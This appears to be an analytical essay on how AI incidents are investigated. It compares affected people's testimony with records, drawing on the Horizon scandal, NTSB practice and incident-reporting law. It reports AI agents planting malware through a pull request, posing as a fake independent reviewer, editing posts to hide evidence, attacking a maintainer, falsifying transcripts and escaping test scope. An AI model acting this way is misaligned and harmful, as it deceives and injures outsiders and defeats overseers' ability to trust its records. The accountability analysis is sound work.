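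Monotony is a better explanation for the driver's wandering gaze than for her watching a television show. She looked down for 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Uber had given her a job that few people could do well for long, but she could have kept her phone out of reach. She was negligent, and Uber's failure to plan for that negligence was a separate fault, which investigators would have missed if they had accepted her distraction as the whole explanation.

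## What affected people know that the record does not

Affected parties can usually establish that harm occurred, how far it went, how the agent's conduct looked from outside, and whether they had agreed to it. In the accountancy case, the client, a furniture maker, knows what the missing receipts were for, what their loss will cost, and whether anyone asked before letting an AI agent work in its folder. Affected parties usually can't tell which system acted, on whose instructions, or why. The furniture maker doesn't know what permissions the agent had or why it skipped a check.

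Outsiders can compare an affected person's account with the record in AISI's July 2026 incident, in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project. A student who argued with the agent later gave an interview, and AISI published parts of what the agent wrote and planned during that argument.

### An argument on GitHub

Gooding's *UK Cyber Test* reports that the most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. During that run, Mythos 5 searched the public internet for words connected with the simulated network it was supposed to break into. Chance matches led it to myNetwork, a real program on GitHub, where programmers share code and discuss changes to it. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) adds that the developer's email address used a domain name the agent had already come across in its test environment. The agent wrongly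 concluded that a machine in the simulated network would download and run the next version of myNetwork.

It used an account called miraholt31 to submit a pull request, a proposed change to a program's code. The change looked like an ordinary bug fix but hid a dropper, which is code that fetches and runs other malicious code.

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, found the pull request in the last week of July. He told Reuters, in a story published by Carrier Management (2026), that after more than 20 unsuccessful internship applications he had been looking for projects to improve his portfolio. He posted a public warning that the pull request contained malware. The agent denied this as miraholt31, then returned as Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany, to say the code was clean. Demir stood by his warning, and the maintainer of myNetwork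 rejected the change "for security reasons".

AISI found out through its own security monitoring, which on the morning of July 28 flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff looked at what the agent was doing and found the pull request. AISI reports that they stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The agent replied to Demir, so he must have posted his warning before AISI shut it down. But he had no reason to send the warning to AISI, and he learned of its involvement only when AISI contacted him.

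### Demir's account and AISI's report

| Point | Demir's account | AISI's report |
|---|---|---|
| Who was arguing with him | Two users, apparently human | One agent with two accounts |
| Whether the code was malicious | Yes | Yes, in three successive versions |
| Purpose of the attack | Sabotage by a hacker | Getting into a simulated network |
| Purpose of the second account | To back up the first | To look like an independent reviewer |
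| Effect of the replies on him | They made him doubt himself | Nothing |

Demir was right about the code and right that miraholt31 was lying. His only mistake was concluding that miraholt31 was human, because "it was clearly lying to me" and he didn't believe an AI could do that to real developers. An investigator should record what a witness observed separately from what the witness concluded, because one can be accurate when the other is not.

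Demir could not have learned from GitHub what the agent was planning or why it had strayed so far from its task, but AISI had information about both. According to the summarised reasoning that AISI published, the agent meant to post the second account's comment a few minutes after its own rebuttal, so that the comment would read "as independent feedback rather than coordinated". Gooding reports that an error in the prompt had put the intended way into the network out of scope, which may have pushed the agent to look elsewhere.

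Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone", and he turned to Anthropic's Claude chatbot to check his suspicions. AISI's transcripts don't show these doubts because they contain only what he posted, and in his posts he stood firm. Someone who read only the transcripts might conclude that the deception had failed completely. His doubts are evidence of how dangerous the tactic was, because a less persistent person might have withdrawn the warning.

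Demir also ran the code in a container, a sealed-off environment for software. Gooding reports that this briefly let the agent run commands inside the container, but that the agent did not get out or obtain any credentials. The Reuters story doesn't mention this, and a careful person could run such a test without noticing that the agent was running commands.

The accounts differ slightly on who deserves credit. AISI's public summary states that a human maintainer caught the malicious code and refused to approve it. It separately mentions a member of the public who opened the code in an isolated environment, but not that this person had warned the maintainer. AISI's longer technical report includes the warning, which came from someone it calls "PERSON_C". SC Media identifies this person as Demir, so the technical report supports his version. Reuters could not reach the maintainer, who may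 or may not have had doubts before Demir posted.

GitHub was an unreliable record of the argument. After Demir's warning, the agent edited its earlier posts, rewrote the history of its code and claimed that the malware was an accidental leftover. AISI and GitHub later removed what the agent had left behind. Reuters checked Demir's story against archived GitHub messages and emails from the time. Anyone who suspects that an agent is attacking them has good reason to save copies straight away, since the agent may be able to change the originals.

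### Harm and consent

In August, UK AISI said its investigations had "not evidenced any resulting real-world harm", though some actions had limited real-world effects. In October, it said that "no real-world harm was caused". On the same day, Anthropic wrote that the agents' actions had "impacted real people and organizations".

The October statement needs more support than the August one. According to Gooding, the agent had sent five file transfers under false names, two of them containing malicious code, and AISI could not establish whether the recipients had opened them. The recipients could say whether they had, or let someone examine their computers. AISI may have heard from them by October, but without their answers it could say only that it had found no evidence of harm.

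The disagreement is also about what counts as harm. Nobody stole anything from Demir, but he spent part of his job search in a dispute with a machine and came to suspect that he had made a false accusation. AISI might reasonably leave this out of a count of security damage, but it would still belong in a description of how the incident affected people.

Neither Demir nor the maintainer had any part in the evaluation, and the maintainer would have known this without evidence. Mythos 5 treated the maintainer as part of a simulation, and Järviniemi and colleagues had to run replays to investigate why. Consent also matters legally, because British law on computer misuse depends on whether access was authorised. The Record asked the Cabinet Office, which oversees AISI, whether anyone had contacted the police and whether the affected parties were considering legal action, but did not immediately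 get an answer.

### An agent whose operator stayed hidden

AISI told Demir what he had been arguing with. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used charting program Matplotlib, had no such help at first. In February 2026 he rejected code from an agent called MJ Rathbun because the project wanted a human behind each contribution. The agent then published an article attacking him by name.

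In his essay *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh describes how the agent went through his past work to portray him as a hypocrite and speculated about his insecurities. He was the best source on his reasons for rejecting the code, and he could show what the article said about him. He could not find out who ran the agent or whether a person had told it to write the article.

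The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer*. The operator had run the agent on OpenClaw and switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did. As a result, none of those companies could have reconstructed the episode from its own logs. The operator presumably could, but an anonymous operator can choose what to reveal, and outsiders have little way to check it. The public must therefore rely on the operator's word about whether the agent attacked Shambaugh on its own initiative, even though the operator has the most reason to say it did.

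### Patients and their charts

Medical researchers have measured how often affected people know of harm that the record leaves out. Hospitals, like the operators of AI agents, write and keep most of the records of their own mistakes.

*Comparing Patient-Reported Hospital Adverse Events with Medical Record Review* (Weissman et al., 2008) studied 998 adults who had been in hospital in Massachusetts in 2003. Interviewers asked the patients about their stay, and physicians used parallel methods to look for adverse events, meaning injuries caused by medical care, in the interviews and the charts. They found at least one adverse event in the interviews of 23% of patients and in the charts of 11%. The 23% includes only patients whose reports physicians classified as describing an adverse event, not everyone who complained.

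The two sources often disagreed about which patients had suffered an event. Kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.20 for adverse events of any kind and 0.33 for serious or life-threatening ones. With event rates of 23% in interviews and 11% in charts, the sources would agree by chance on about 71% of patients (0.23 × 0.11 + 0.77 × 0.89), mostly because neither contained an event. A kappa of 0.20 corresponds to about 77% agreement, which implies roughly 55 patients with an event in both sources, 175 with one only in the interview and 55 with one only in the chart.

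The interviews found more than the charts, but interviews alone would have missed about half of what the charts contained. The charts showed 11 events that were both serious and preventable, and the interviews added another 21. Nine of those 21 came to light only after the patient had gone home, when the hospital was no longer keeping notes. The transcript of an agent's run also stops when the run ends, which in the accountancy case was eleven days before the client discovered the loss.

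Weissman and colleagues interviewed patients 6 to 12 months after they left hospital. By then some had probably forgotten details, and patients who had died or were too ill could not take part. Interviews may therefore miss some of the worst harm.

Newer research suggests that testimony adds less when investigators already have good records. *Families as Partners in Hospital Error and Adverse Event Surveillance* (Khan et al., 2017) followed 989 children at four US hospitals. The researchers were already searching charts, asking staff and reading the hospitals' incident reports. Adding families' reports raised the rate of errors found from 39.7 to 45.9 per 1,000 patient-days, or about 16%. But families reported errors at five times the rate of the hospitals' incident reporting systems. An operator that relies on its staff to report its agents' mistakes has more to gain from asking customers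 than one that already searches its logs.

Affected people can also correct a record. In a survey by Bell and colleagues (2020), 21% of 22,889 patients who had read their doctors' notes said they had found a mistake, and 42% of those patients considered the mistake serious. Nobody checked these reports against independent evidence, so some of the supposed mistakes may have been accurate notes that the patient disliked or misunderstood.

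The percentages probably do not carry over to AI agents. Software records every command automatically, while a nurse has to decide what to write in a chart, so the record should leave out less of what an agent did. It could easily leave out more of the consequences, because a hospital at least examines its patients, while an agent's operator may never meet the people the agent has harmed.

### When courts believed the computer

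Automatic records can also be wrong, and in Britain the people who knew this were disbelieved for years. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran many Post Office branches and had to cover any shortfall in their accounts. From 1999 the Post Office used Horizon, an accounting system built and run by Fujitsu, to calculate how much cash each branch should hold. When a branch held less, the Post Office often treated the difference as theft or false accounting. It prosecuted more than 700 people between 1999 and 2015.

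A fault found in 2015 at Dalmellington in Scotland shows how a shortfall could arise. A sub-postmaster received £8,000 in cash and entered the delivery, but the screen did not move on. Each time the sub-postmaster pressed Enter again, Horizon recorded another delivery. It recorded four deliveries, totalling £32,000, and reported that £24,000 was missing. The sub-postmaster knew that only £8,000 had arrived, but lacked the knowledge of the software needed to explain the other £24,000.

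Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called the Post Office's helpline 91 times in early 2004 about shortfalls he could not explain. The Post Office sued him, and in 2007 the High Court concluded that Horizon had been working properly and ruled against him. Legal costs of about £321,000 bankrupted him. He made the calls before the lawsuit, and someone stealing the money would have had little reason to keep reporting it missing.

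The High Court found in 2019 that Horizon contained faults capable of causing shortfalls. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament cancelled hundreds more by law in 2024. The public inquiry said in its first report, in July 2025, that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. The accounts would never have shown these deaths, and the inquiry learned of them largely from families and colleagues.

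Each sub-postmaster could see only one branch, and helpline staff told many of them that nobody else had the problem. Together, their complaints would have been much stronger evidence of a fault than any one alone. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 1% chance that the software is faulty, and that a complaint like Castleton's is twice as likely if it is faulty than if it is not. One complaint raises the estimate only to about 2%, but ten independent complaints raise it to about 91%. The second figure would be too high if people had copied one another's stories, but in the early years most sub-postmasters did not know the others existed.

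### The presumption that computers work

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Previously, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been operating properly. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repeal in 1997 because it considered the requirement burdensome and of little use. The repeal took effect in 2000, while the Post Office was still introducing Horizon, and courts fell back on an older presumption about mechanical instruments.

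The presumption stops applying once a defendant raises a real doubt about the computer, and the prosecution then has to prove that it was reliable. But the best evidence of a fault is usually the list of known errors, which the system's owner keeps. A sub-postmaster could say that the money had never existed, and the prosecution could reply that a thief would say the same thing.

The word "properly" is also a problem. Horizon handled most transactions correctly, as large programs with many faults generally do, so evidence that it usually worked was weak evidence about one disputed shortfall. Likewise, even if an agent's log was accurate every time somebody checked it, that is weak evidence about a disputed entry nobody has checked.

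Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption. It wanted to focus on software-generated evidence and leave out routine material such as text messages and breathalyser readings. The presumption was still in force when the consultation closed. Marshall and other specialists had earlier proposed that a party relying on a computer record should first disclose the system's known faults and then, if those faults could matter, prove that they had not affected the record.

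Changing the rule of evidence would not have prevented every wrongful conviction. The Court of Appeal criticised the Post Office mainly for failing to investigate Horizon properly and to disclose what it knew about the system's problems, and a company willing to withhold its list of errors under one rule might withhold it under another. But if the rule had required the list, it would have been obvious when the list was missing.

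### Testimonial injustice

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker's word too little credibility. Her main example is Tom Robinson in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a black man whose truthful evidence a white jury will not believe. Robinson loses his freedom, but Fricker thinks the jury also wrongs him as someone who can know things and tell others about them.

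An honest mistake is not testimonial injustice in this sense. A judge who trusted Horizon because an expert witness said it was sound may have been wrong without being prejudiced. The Post Office instructed its investigators to classify suspects by race in offensive terms, according to a document that became public in 2023. This is some evidence of prejudice within the organisation, but it does not show that race decided any particular case, and the Post Office disbelieved white sub-postmasters too. Many of them seem to have suffered mainly because others trusted Horizon too much.

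Fricker focuses on people who are given too little credibility. José Medina argued in 2011 that hearers tend to judge credibility by comparison, so giving one party too much can leave another with too little. His account fits the Post Office's Horizon software better, because each time the Post Office treated Horizon as infallible, it made the person who contradicted the software look like a liar.

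It also helps explain what happened to Demir. The agent invented Lena Brandt and presented her as an independent reviewer. Demir thought two colleagues disagreed with him, and he began to lose confidence in himself. Prejudice played no part, so Fricker's definition does not apply. But an investigator who counted opinions on the GitHub page would have found two accounts against one and could also have wrongly doubted him.

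Fricker asks hearers to notice when prejudice may be making them trust a speaker less, and to correct for it, though she does not think they should believe everyone. In an AI incident, correcting for prejudice could mean asking what the person was able to observe before comparing their account with the system's log.

### Mistaken witnesses and unnoticed harm

Affected people also make mistakes, and sometimes lie. Demir mistook an agent for a human, and Hugging Face guessed wrong about the kind of model that had attacked it. In the study by Khan and colleagues, families reported 255 incidents, and physicians classified 132 of them as safety concerns. Most of the rest were complaints about other aspects of care. People seeking compensation may exaggerate their losses.

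Even in the Horizon cases, the courts did not accept every claim. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal upheld three of the 42 convictions before it because those prosecutions had not depended on Horizon's figures. The court checked whether other evidence supported each conviction, which is better than deciding in advance to trust either the sub-postmasters or the software. The furniture maker's claim should be tested the same way. The client's word is good evidence that the receipts were the only copies, but an investigator could still search the client's mailbox for scans.

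A harder problem is that some affected parties never notice anything. Gooding reports that in another of AISI's runs, Mythos 5 planted code that ran inside at least 53 containers belonging to Dependabot, a GitHub service that keeps software up to date. AISI found no sign that the code had escaped the containers or compromised GitHub's own systems, but because the code ran unnoticed, nobody complained. Anthropic did not discover its January 2026 intrusion until August, so it could not notify the affected organisations before then. Individuals may have even less chance of noticing. A job applicant unfairly rejected by an agent sees only a rejection letter, while the evidence of unfairness is in how the agent treated other applicants.

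A lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence that an agent has done no harm, so someone also has to search the records. After the July incident, AISI began scanning about 40,000 older test transcripts, which contain close to four million messages according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026). If such a search finds something, telling the people affected also helps gather evidence, because they can check their own files and say what they lost.

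## Who can obtain which records

The furniture maker can search its own mailbox, but other companies hold the records that would explain the deletion. The accountancy firm has the transcript and the file server's log, and the developer has the model and its training data. The furniture maker can ask both companies for these records, but both can refuse at first.

The table shows who can usually obtain which records when an agent runs on a closed commercial model, meaning that the developer does not release the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). "May ask" means the holder can refuse. "May order" means the law gives some power to demand the records, though often a narrow one.

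| Party | Raw reasoning | Transcripts | Server logs | Training data | The model itself | Staff interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Holds | Holds, until it deletes them | Holds its own | Holds | Holds | Own staff |
| Operator | Usually lacks | Holds | Holds its own | Lacks | Can run it, lacks the weights | Own staff |
| User | Usually lacks | Holds own conversation | Lacks | Lacks | Can run public versions | May ask |
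| Affected party | Lacks | May ask | Holds its own | Lacks | Can run public versions | May ask |
| Independent investigator | May ask | May ask | May ask | May ask | May ask | May ask |
| Regulator | May order, where a law allows | May order, where a law allows | May order, where a law allows | May order, where a law allows | May order, where a law allows | May order, where a law allows |
| Court | May order in a lawsuit | May order in a lawsuit | May order in a lawsuit | May order in a lawsuit | May order in a lawsuit | May order testimony |

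Even a cooperative operator may be unable to supply every record. If the developer gave the accountancy firm only summarised reasoning, the firm never had the original. The furniture maker would have to ask for it from the developer, with which it has no contract. If the firm had used an open-weight model, it could have kept the raw reasoning and the model itself.

Affected parties may also have to act before they know whom to ask. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion five days before OpenAI publicly admitted responsibility. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* points out that a victim may have a duty to notify others while someone else still holds the facts needed to classify the incident. The victim may have to decide what to tell clients, insurers and the police without knowing whether a criminal, a state or a laboratory's test caused the attack.

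The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its British counterpart let individuals ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. The organisation normally has a month to reply. Demir, the student who argued with AISI's agent, could in principle ask AISI for the personal data about him in its transcripts, though exemptions might apply. The right covers only data about the person who asks, and companies such as the furniture maker don't have it.

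### What METR asked for and what it got

On July 28, 2026, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. It also wanted them to have complete transcripts or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident, and to be able to interview staff and search training data, for instance to find out how often similar incidents had occurred during training. For the most thorough investigations, METR added ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes.

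METR reached its agreement with OpenAI the next day, on much narrower terms. Its agreement with Anthropic, which Anthropic announced on September 9, is broader.

| Term | METR's July list | Agreement with OpenAI | Agreement with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, in three visits | Eight weeks, extendable if both agree |
| Subject | The misconduct and its root causes | Seven agreed questions | All four of Claude's intrusions |
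| Transcripts | Complete | About 1,300, nearly all from July 7 or later | Wide access, including outside the dates of the incidents |
| Models | Run every model involved | No access to the main one | Not mentioned |
| Staff | Interviews | Nine researchers, in some depth | Employees may share confidential information |
| Training data | Searches, and ideally ablation tests | None | Not mentioned |
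| Control | Independent researchers lead the work or review it in depth | OpenAI could redact non-public information | Not mentioned |

"Not mentioned" refers to Anthropic's public summary of the agreement, so the contract itself may cover these points.

At OpenAI, the seven questions covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the test had contributed to the misconduct. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The agreement excluded three subjects that METR had named for a thorough investigation: whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

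Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says METR could examine the period from July 7 to 13, but METR says OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13. The difference matters little because METR received almost nothing from before July 7. OpenAI said it chose June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory, the shared package store, on that day. The agreement did not let METR check this, so the investigation's start date depended on an unverified statement by the company under investigation.

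METR could not query the research model that had carried out most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable precaution after the model had broken into another company, but it also prevented outsiders from running the kind of replays that later changed Anthropic's diagnosis of Mythos 5. Supervised access to a copy on an isolated machine might have allowed those replays while keeping the model contained.

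Outsiders other than METR were also involved. OpenAI says in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that it engaged advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR did not see the report before publication.

The Anthropic agreement comes closer to METR's list, mainly because employees can speak about confidential matters. An interview is much less useful if the employee has to stop whenever an answer touches on training. Anthropic also says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, although an extension needs Anthropic's consent. Separately, Anthropic released the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so outsiders can check Anthropic's interpretation without signing an agreement.

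In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" for general risk assessments. Although Anthropic chose to give this standing access, it could help in a later incident because investigators would already know where the company keeps its records and what to ask for.

### Whether the work is independent

Some readers of METR's OpenAI report reject the word "independent" in its title. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* wrote that OpenAI had broad editorial control over the report and could punish unwelcome findings by refusing access next time. This commenter praised the researchers but criticized OpenAI's terms. Another objected that the team was too small, that the scope was too narrow, and that it was dangerous to use one of the models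 involved in the attack as an analyst. A third thought METR should have withdrawn when it could not obtain records from when the agents first began to coordinate.

METR concedes part of this in a footnote to its report, where it writes that its work depends on good relationships with companies and that it knew its findings might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. These considerations affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive conclusions. When asked about causes on LessWrong, METR replied that root causes were outside the agreed scope.

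Money is probably a smaller part of the problem than access, which METR could not replace. METR took no payment from OpenAI, and it could replace the free credits, whose value of about $400,000 is less than 1% of the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR had raised in the previous six months.

The history of the drafts is better evidence of how much freedom METR had. On August 3, METR asked for a wider set of data but offered to carry on without it if it could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose that option, saying the full set would take much longer to assemble. METR's next draft warned how much data was missing, and OpenAI then invited METR back to study a more complete set.

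METR learned only on its third visit that agents had successfully falsified tool calls. Under the original plan for a two-day investigation, the public would not have learned of this from METR. The right to describe what was missing seems to have given METR leverage over how complete its records were, but it gave METR no comparable influence over the questions, which both sides had settled at the start.

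So the report is better evidence on the questions it answers than its harshest critics suggest. It contains findings that embarrass OpenAI and contradicts the company's description of the agents' main motive. But readers cannot take reassurance from the subjects it doesn't cover. OpenAI had excluded the question of whether similar attacks had happened before, so METR did not examine it.

The effect of redaction also depends on what investigators are allowed to say about it. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report. OpenAI limited the report to thirty extracts of raw reasoning, although METR's private version had more than a hundred. METR paraphrased some of the others and labeled them as paraphrases.

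METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement.

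A company's right to block a review is harder for readers to correct for. Anthropic had that right when Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed part of its August risk report. It didn't block or redact anything, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. But if companies can block reviews, the published ones may be more favourable than the whole set, and outsiders can't count how many were blocked.

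### The air-crash party system

OpenAI itself invited the people who investigated it. In a US air-crash investigation, by contrast, the company takes part at the invitation of the NTSB, the federal safety board that investigated the Uber crash. The NTSB can legally compel evidence by subpoena, takes custody of wreckage and flight recorders, and decides which questions to pursue.

The NTSB has too few specialists to understand every aircraft and engine, so it brings in others through what it calls the party system. It names organisations whose products, employees or activities were involved in the crash and which can supply technical staff. These usually include the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aviation, takes part by right. The parties' specialists work in groups led by the NTSB, help to establish the facts and may propose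 conclusions. The NTSB's own staff write the analysis, and its board decides the probable cause.

The NTSB's rules exclude lawyers and anyone who represents claimants or insurers, because it wants people who can explain a failed component rather than people preparing a lawsuit. Victims' families receive briefings but have no part in the investigation. But a manufacturer's engineers, who can explain the component, also work for a likely defendant.

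*Safety in the Skies* (1999), a study that the NTSB commissioned from RAND, a research organisation, concluded that the parties had an inherent conflict of interest, because the same crash could expose them to large claims, and that the NTSB relied heavily on their expertise. It recommended that the NTSB draw more on outside specialists, such as those at NASA, military laboratories and universities, so that it could check what the parties told it. RAND didn't propose abolishing the system.

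The NTSB can also discipline a party. In April 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in California after the company published information about the crash without the board's approval. Tesla said it had left by choice. In June 2024 the board cut off Boeing's access to investigative material after the company shared non-public details about the panel that blew off an Alaska Airlines jet. METR has no comparable sanction against a developer. It can publish a complaint or withdraw, but it could lose access to the evidence if it does either.

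In an AI incident, the party system would let an investigator keep the help of the developer's engineers, who are best able to explain its training records, without letting the developer control the scope of the investigation. Hugging Face could probably qualify as a party because its systems were involved and its engineers held important logs, but Demir and the furniture maker probably could not. Excluding them would repeat part of what went wrong with Horizon, when the sub-postmasters could not examine the system.

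An AI version of the NTSB process could admit affected people's technical experts to the fact-finding, on the same confidentiality terms as the developer's engineers. The NTSB's concern about lawsuits would still apply, but its present rule excludes only the affected people's side, even though the companies it admits also have an interest in any lawsuit.

The United States has no such body for AI. Its main centre of technical expertise, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has an annual budget of about $10 million, according to CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), compared with about $88 million for the UK's AISI. In an investigation on the scale of METR's, model credits alone would use about 4% of the US center's annual budget.

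### Reporting laws in US states

Three states have passed laws requiring developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents." California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, so only California's law was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Developers generally have 15 days to report an incident in California and will have 72 hours in New York.

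In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined whether the attack would count as a critical safety incident. The three laws define the term identically, with four categories. Three of the categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The attack fits none of these three.

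The fourth category covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought the attack might meet the first two conditions, since ExploitGym was not designed to elicit an attack on a real company. They considered the catastrophic risk condition the hardest to satisfy.

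METR's report, published a month later, strengthened the case on deception by showing that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts. In a later article quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena wrote, "The goal wasn't just to cheat, but to hide it." But the agents mostly meant to fool an automated scorer, and a lawyer could dispute whether a scorer that OpenAI never set up counts as one of its controls.

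Under this definition, whether a developer has to report may depend on what its agents were trying to do, and only the developer holds the transcripts that contain the evidence. If the developer decides it doesn't have to report, a regulator that doubts its reading has no report to start from. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected behaviour, dangerous capabilities and security failures even without proof of deception or harm.

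A report may also contain very little information. Existing laws require little more than the incident's date and a short summary, so they would not have produced the prompts, the transcripts or the earlier warnings at OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have investigative powers, because officials often won't know which details they need until after an incident. Illinois will go further than the other two states by requiring large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, but a yearly audit is not an investigation of a particular incident.

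Affected people have a small role. California's law requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public as well as from developers. Somebody like Demir could send a warning there, but would have no right to see the developer's reply.

### Demands from Congress

Members of Congress tried to obtain records by letter. On August 10, Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for its logs. The company replied on August 31 by referring him to its presentation, its blog post and the published reports. Casar (2026) called this insufficient and wrote that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was not public release.

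The voluntary reports had left several of his questions unanswered. He wanted to know whether OpenAI had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests, how often its models had reached the internet without permission, and what had become of the data and credentials that the agents took. The last question matters directly to the people whose data was taken. He also pointed out that both reports described the agents' prompt and scoring incentives without publishing them.

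A week later, Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator, asked whether OpenAI had denied METR and Redwood anything they requested, and whether they had received the complete prompt logs and the records of how OpenAI had coordinated the agents. His letter cites researchers who found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. If those agents were OpenAI's, the message board that METR studied was only part of the problem, and OpenAI, which chose the scope of the inquiry, had left out the rest. METR could not have settled the matter because its remit did not cover earlier uses of message boards.

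Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions and said that a Senate subcommittee planned to investigate, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. An investigation could be more forceful than a letter from a single member, because committees and subcommittees can issue subpoenas, while members cannot compel an answer on their own.

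Platformer notes that OpenAI was under no obligation to publish as much detail as it did. OpenAI deserves credit for that, but when disclosure is voluntary, the amount of evidence depends on each company's choices. CNAS cites Greenblatt's observation that companies face more pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders than incidents that stay within their own systems. In June 2026, Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill on mandatory incident reporting. A separate bill from Blumenthal would require independent audits.

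### Rights to records in Europe

The EU's AI Act creates duties to keep records, duties to report incidents and a right to complain, but these provisions cover different systems and take effect at different times.

The logging duty applies to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes AI used to select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. These systems must be able to record events automatically. Their providers and the organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months, much longer than the 30-day limits common among developers. Providers must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them, or sooner after a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

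These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. A rejected job applicant will therefore have to wait for these duties to apply. The accountancy firm's agent probably falls outside the high-risk category, because tidying a client's folder is not among the listed uses.

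Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separately been required to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission has been able to enforce this requirement since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can fine a developer that refuses. On paper, these powers come closer to METR's list than those in any of the other laws, and the Commission can use them without a developer's invitation.

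The Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, so OpenAI could argue that the exemption covers the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

Anyone who has grounds to think somebody has broken the Act can complain to a national market surveillance authority. The complainant doesn't need to have been a customer, so the right to complain could help people harmed by an agent they never used. But a complaint doesn't entitle them to any records, and the authority decides what to investigate.

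Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence if the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

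If a defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective, and the defendant has to prove otherwise. Courts can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely. These presumptions are roughly the reverse of the one that English courts applied in the Horizon cases.

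The furniture maker could not use the directive, because only individuals can claim under it and it does not cover data used for professional purposes. Someone whose home assistant had erased the only copies of family photographs would have a better chance of obtaining the logs than a business that had lost the documents for an insurance claim. The client would have to rely on its contract with the accountancy firm or on national law.

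In 2025 the Commission also withdrew the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems in a wider range of cases.

### Crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

A US lawsuit shows which records a court can obtain and how long that can take. On April 25, 2019, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver was reaching for a phone he had dropped and had his foot on the accelerator.

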